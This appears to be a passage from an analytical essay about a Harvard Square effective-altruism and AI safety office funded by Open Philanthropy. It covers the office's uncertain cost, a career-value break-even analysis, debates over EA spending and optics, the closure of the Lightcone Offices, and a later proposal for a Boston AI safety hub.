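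The total cost is uncertain because Open Philanthropy recommended a second grant, of $7,644,020, in April 2023, which could have replaced the first or added to it. Open Philanthropy wrote only that the new grant "follows" the first. Both grants went to the same charity, which had changed its name from CEA to Effective Ventures. Open Philanthropy's *Effective Ventures Foundation USA — Harvard Square Coworking Space* (2023) gives the same purpose and number of people as the first grant.

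The second grant seems more likely to have replaced the first than to have added to it. Open Philanthropy described both grants as support for a five-year lease, and a five-year lease ending in August 2027 would have begun in August 2022, so both were probably for the same lease. A funder covering an overrun would also be more likely to add a small fraction of the original budget than another 86% of it. But this is an inference, and adding the two grants together could give a total nearly twice the true cost.

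Ahmid didn't explain why the project failed. The break-up of Effective Ventures fits the dates better than FTX's bankruptcy does, because Open Philanthropy recommended the second grant five months after the bankruptcy and so evidently still wanted the office. In November 2023 the trustees of Effective Ventures' British arm decided to turn all of its projects into independent organisations, according to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024). The second grant had gone to the American arm, but the two were closely tied and ran several projects together. A charity that is winding down has little reason to open a new office. Low demand, running costs or worries about appearances could also have contributed.

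In March 2024 Effective Ventures decided to sell Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that it used for workshops and conferences. An owner can recover much of its money by selling, but a tenant can only look for someone to take over the rent and may recover little of what it spent on building work.

### How many careers would pay for it

The case for spending so much rests on the value of a single career. In a 2021 plan for campus centres, CEA valued ten highly engaged alumni at about $80 million, before adjusting for counterfactuals. At $8 million per person, the office would have to change the careers of about 1.1 people in five years to justify the first Harvard Square grant. That seems easily achievable for an office a few minutes from thousands of Harvard students.

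At a hundredth of that value, or $80,000 per career, the office would have to change about 111 careers, or 22 a year. That would be far more than the roughly seven careers the UBC group knows of, or the roughly 15 the Georgia Tech group counts.

If the office only makes each person ten percentage points more likely to enter the field, it has to reach ten times as many people. The break-even number is the cost of the office divided by the value of a career, divided again by the increase in each person's chance of having that career. For the first grant, that gives:

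| Value of one career | People needed if the office is decisive for each | People needed if it adds ten percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| $8 million | 1.1 | 11 |
| $800,000 | 11 | 111 |
| $80,000 | 111 | 1,109 |

The figures range from one that makes the office look like a bargain (top left) to one that makes it look absurd (bottom right). A careful comparison between groups might narrow down how much an office changes people's chances. The value of a career is much harder to estimate, because it depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much one more person can do about it. Someone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone, and that a good researcher could noticeably reduce the risk, may find $8 million too low.

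CEA's figure is also an average. If one of the ten alumni accounts for most of the $80 million, the other nine average much less than $8 million, and an office could change several careers without changing one that valuable. CEA had a stake in the number too, since a high value for alumni made its own plan look better.

The numbers in the table also depend on the office opening. If CEA had thought there was a 50% chance of spending the whole grant and ending up with an empty office, it should have doubled every number.

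The office was also meant for professionals, who would have benefited mostly by doing better work. A cheaper office could have provided some of that benefit. Open Philanthropy's *Effective Altruism Canada Toronto Coworking Space* records about $135,378 for a one-year lease for roughly fifteen people working on AI safety, or about $9,000 each. The Harvard Square office would have cost $26,500 more per person per year, though its budget also covered refurbishment, and rents in the two cities differ. If an organisation spends $150,000 a year on each researcher, the more expensive office would have to make them about 18% more productive than the cheaper one to justify the extra cost, unless they also did a lot of good by meeting students.

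### How the spending looked

The most prominent criticism of the movement's new spending appeared on the EA Forum a month before Ahmid and Michel's announcement. Rosenfeld (2022), in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, responded to spending such as free flights to conferences, paid retreats and weekly restaurant dinners for student groups. He thought most of this was probably worth the money, but he worried that many people saw it as "not only wasteful but also self-serving". He had recently been answering objections to the spending more often than objections to the movement's ideas.

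Some of these complaints came from committed members, and one came from a sympathetic student who might otherwise have been more involved. A movement that puts off people who dislike waste will tend to end up with members who tolerate it. Rosenfeld also warned that one funder's badly judged purchase could attract headlines even if every other funder was careful.

He reminded readers that about $5,000 spent elsewhere could save a life. By that measure, the first Harvard Square grant could have saved around 1,775 people. Someone who accepts CEA's valuation of careers can answer this objection, but a first-year student who has just heard about the meditation room probably doesn't accept that valuation yet.

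The people planning the office had thought about this. In August 2022 Ahmid, posting as Kaleem (2022), asked for help with the name in *What should we call the Harvard EA office?*. An organiser called levin didn't want it to include "EA", partly because a nice central office would invite "hypocrisy charges" from people who hadn't considered how such offices affect productivity. Another commenter suggested the Harvard Square Longtermist Space, after longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. A neutral name might have avoided some casual criticism, but students who later learned why it was chosen would have had another reason to distrust the organisers.

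It is hard to know whether outsiders would have objected. The Harvard Crimson's article on AISST did not comment on the group's much smaller office, and the larger one never opened, so campus reporters had little to write about.

Several people replied to Rosenfeld that frugality puts people off too. One commenter, evhub, said that when he first got involved, the movement's reluctance to pay for retreats and student groups made him doubt that its members took their ideals seriously. Ben West said job candidates asked him less often why salaries were so high than why they weren't far above market rates if the work was so important. Ryan Carey pointed out that a movement with a frugal past will have attracted frugal people, so its members probably overestimate how much outsiders mind spending.

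These are anecdotes, as Rosenfeld's were, and they come from people who joined and stayed. People who left because free dinners put them off are unlikely to comment on the EA Forum. West's candidates were also looking for jobs, and a high salary appeals to them differently from how a smart office appeals to a student who is unsure whether a club is sincere.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, replied more usefully that frugality used to show that members were altruistic because it was hard to fake, but that the movement now needed other signals. He suggested, among other things, giving away at least 10% of one's income, which is compatible with working in a pleasant office. He also thought that frugal groups miss things that are clearly worth buying, such as a larger table at a student fair. That is a good argument for the table, but a five-year lease needs a stronger one because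 it is harder to reverse.

### Motivated reasoning and the closure of Lightcone

Rosenfeld's second concern was about judgement. He imagined a first-year student who finds that starting a group brings pay, travel and free conferences. That student would have little reason to look hard for flaws in the ideas behind the group. Rosenfeld had spoken to several organisers who weren't convinced of longtermism but were pursuing the funding anyway.

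He mentioned offices only in passing, in a suggestion credited to someone called Andrew that university groups publish rough cost-benefit analyses of their main expenses, including "deciding whether to get an office". But his argument applies fairly directly to offices. A student whose desk, dinners and closest friends are all in the AI safety office could lose them all by deciding that the risk is exaggerated. The friendships that are supposed to make an office work also help to keep people in the field, whether or not they have good reasons to be there.

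Dave Banerjee, a former president of Columbia University's effective altruism group, made related complaints in 2023. He criticised how university groups reason, argued that retreats can be manipulative and thought that paying student organisers might do harm. These complaints were about the groups' habits and incentives rather than the spaces they used. A group that met in a borrowed classroom could have all of these problems, and a group with an office could avoid them, for instance by making clear that members who change their minds can still use it.

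Rosenfeld thought careful grantmakers might limit the damage, but saw that this would leave the movement relying on the judgement of very few people. The same funder backed the Harvard Square project twice.

The Lightcone Offices in Berkeley, California, closed on 24 March 2023 because the person in charge changed his mind. They were a co-working space for professionals, many of them in AI safety, and cost about $110,000 a month, not counting the time of Lightcone's own staff. That is $1.32 million a year, or about three-quarters of what the first Harvard Square grant allowed. Lightcone had intended to move the offices to an inn it was taking over nearby.

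Oliver Habryka, who ran Lightcone, had valued the offices because he assumed the people using them were broadly on track to solve important problems. He had been losing confidence in this for some time, and FTX's collapse weakened it further. He wanted to stop, rethink Lightcone's relationship with effective altruism and build different things.

Habryka's objection goes further than Rosenfeld's because it would apply even if nobody outside had noticed the rent. An office helps people do more of whatever they are already doing, so if their work is useless, the rent is wasted, and if it is harmful, the office adds to the harm. The break-even table doesn't include careers with a negative value. Habryka's reasons are hard for others to check because they depend on his view of a whole community. The funder of the Harvard Square office didn't draw the same conclusion, and recommended its second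 grant the month after Lightcone closed.

### The proposal for a Boston AI safety hub

In March 2025 Topaz and Covarrubias, who worked at Kairos, asked who would like to work from a new AI safety hub beside Harvard. The hub had 24 rooms, 36 desks, ten phone booths and more than 75 live plants. It was very probably in the office that CEA had built. The sublease listing for that office also had 24 rooms, made up of 14 private offices, nine meeting rooms and one board room. Topaz and Covarrubias mentioned a climbing gym directly below the hub and a comedy club in the building, and the Abbot has both.

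If it was the same office, it was a better deal in 2025 than in 2022. CEA had already paid for the refurbishment, so the hub only had to be worth its rent and running costs. A tenant with an empty office may also accept a low rent. But Topaz and Covarrubias expected people to move in around late summer or early autumn, which would have left about two years on the lease.

Topaz and Covarrubias were also more cautious than Ahmid and Michel, who had already decided to open an office when they asked for expressions of interest, mainly to help with the design and to find occupants. Topaz and Covarrubias asked before committing to a lease and said their decision would depend partly on the response. They planned to charge organisations a standard rate, with more flexible terms for academics and people on small budgets. Charging would have been a useful test of the space's value, since an organisation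 that pays for a desk presumably expects to benefit from it.

There is no public sign that the hub opened. CEA was still on the landlord's plans in March 2026, but those plans may not list subtenants. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative has three offices in Harvard Square, two of them in the same building, but it hasn't published which buildings it uses, so one office could be in the Abbot. Money may be less of an obstacle than it was, at least for Kairos, where the hub's proposers worked. Kairos has since raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work, including events, support for student groups and starting new organisations.
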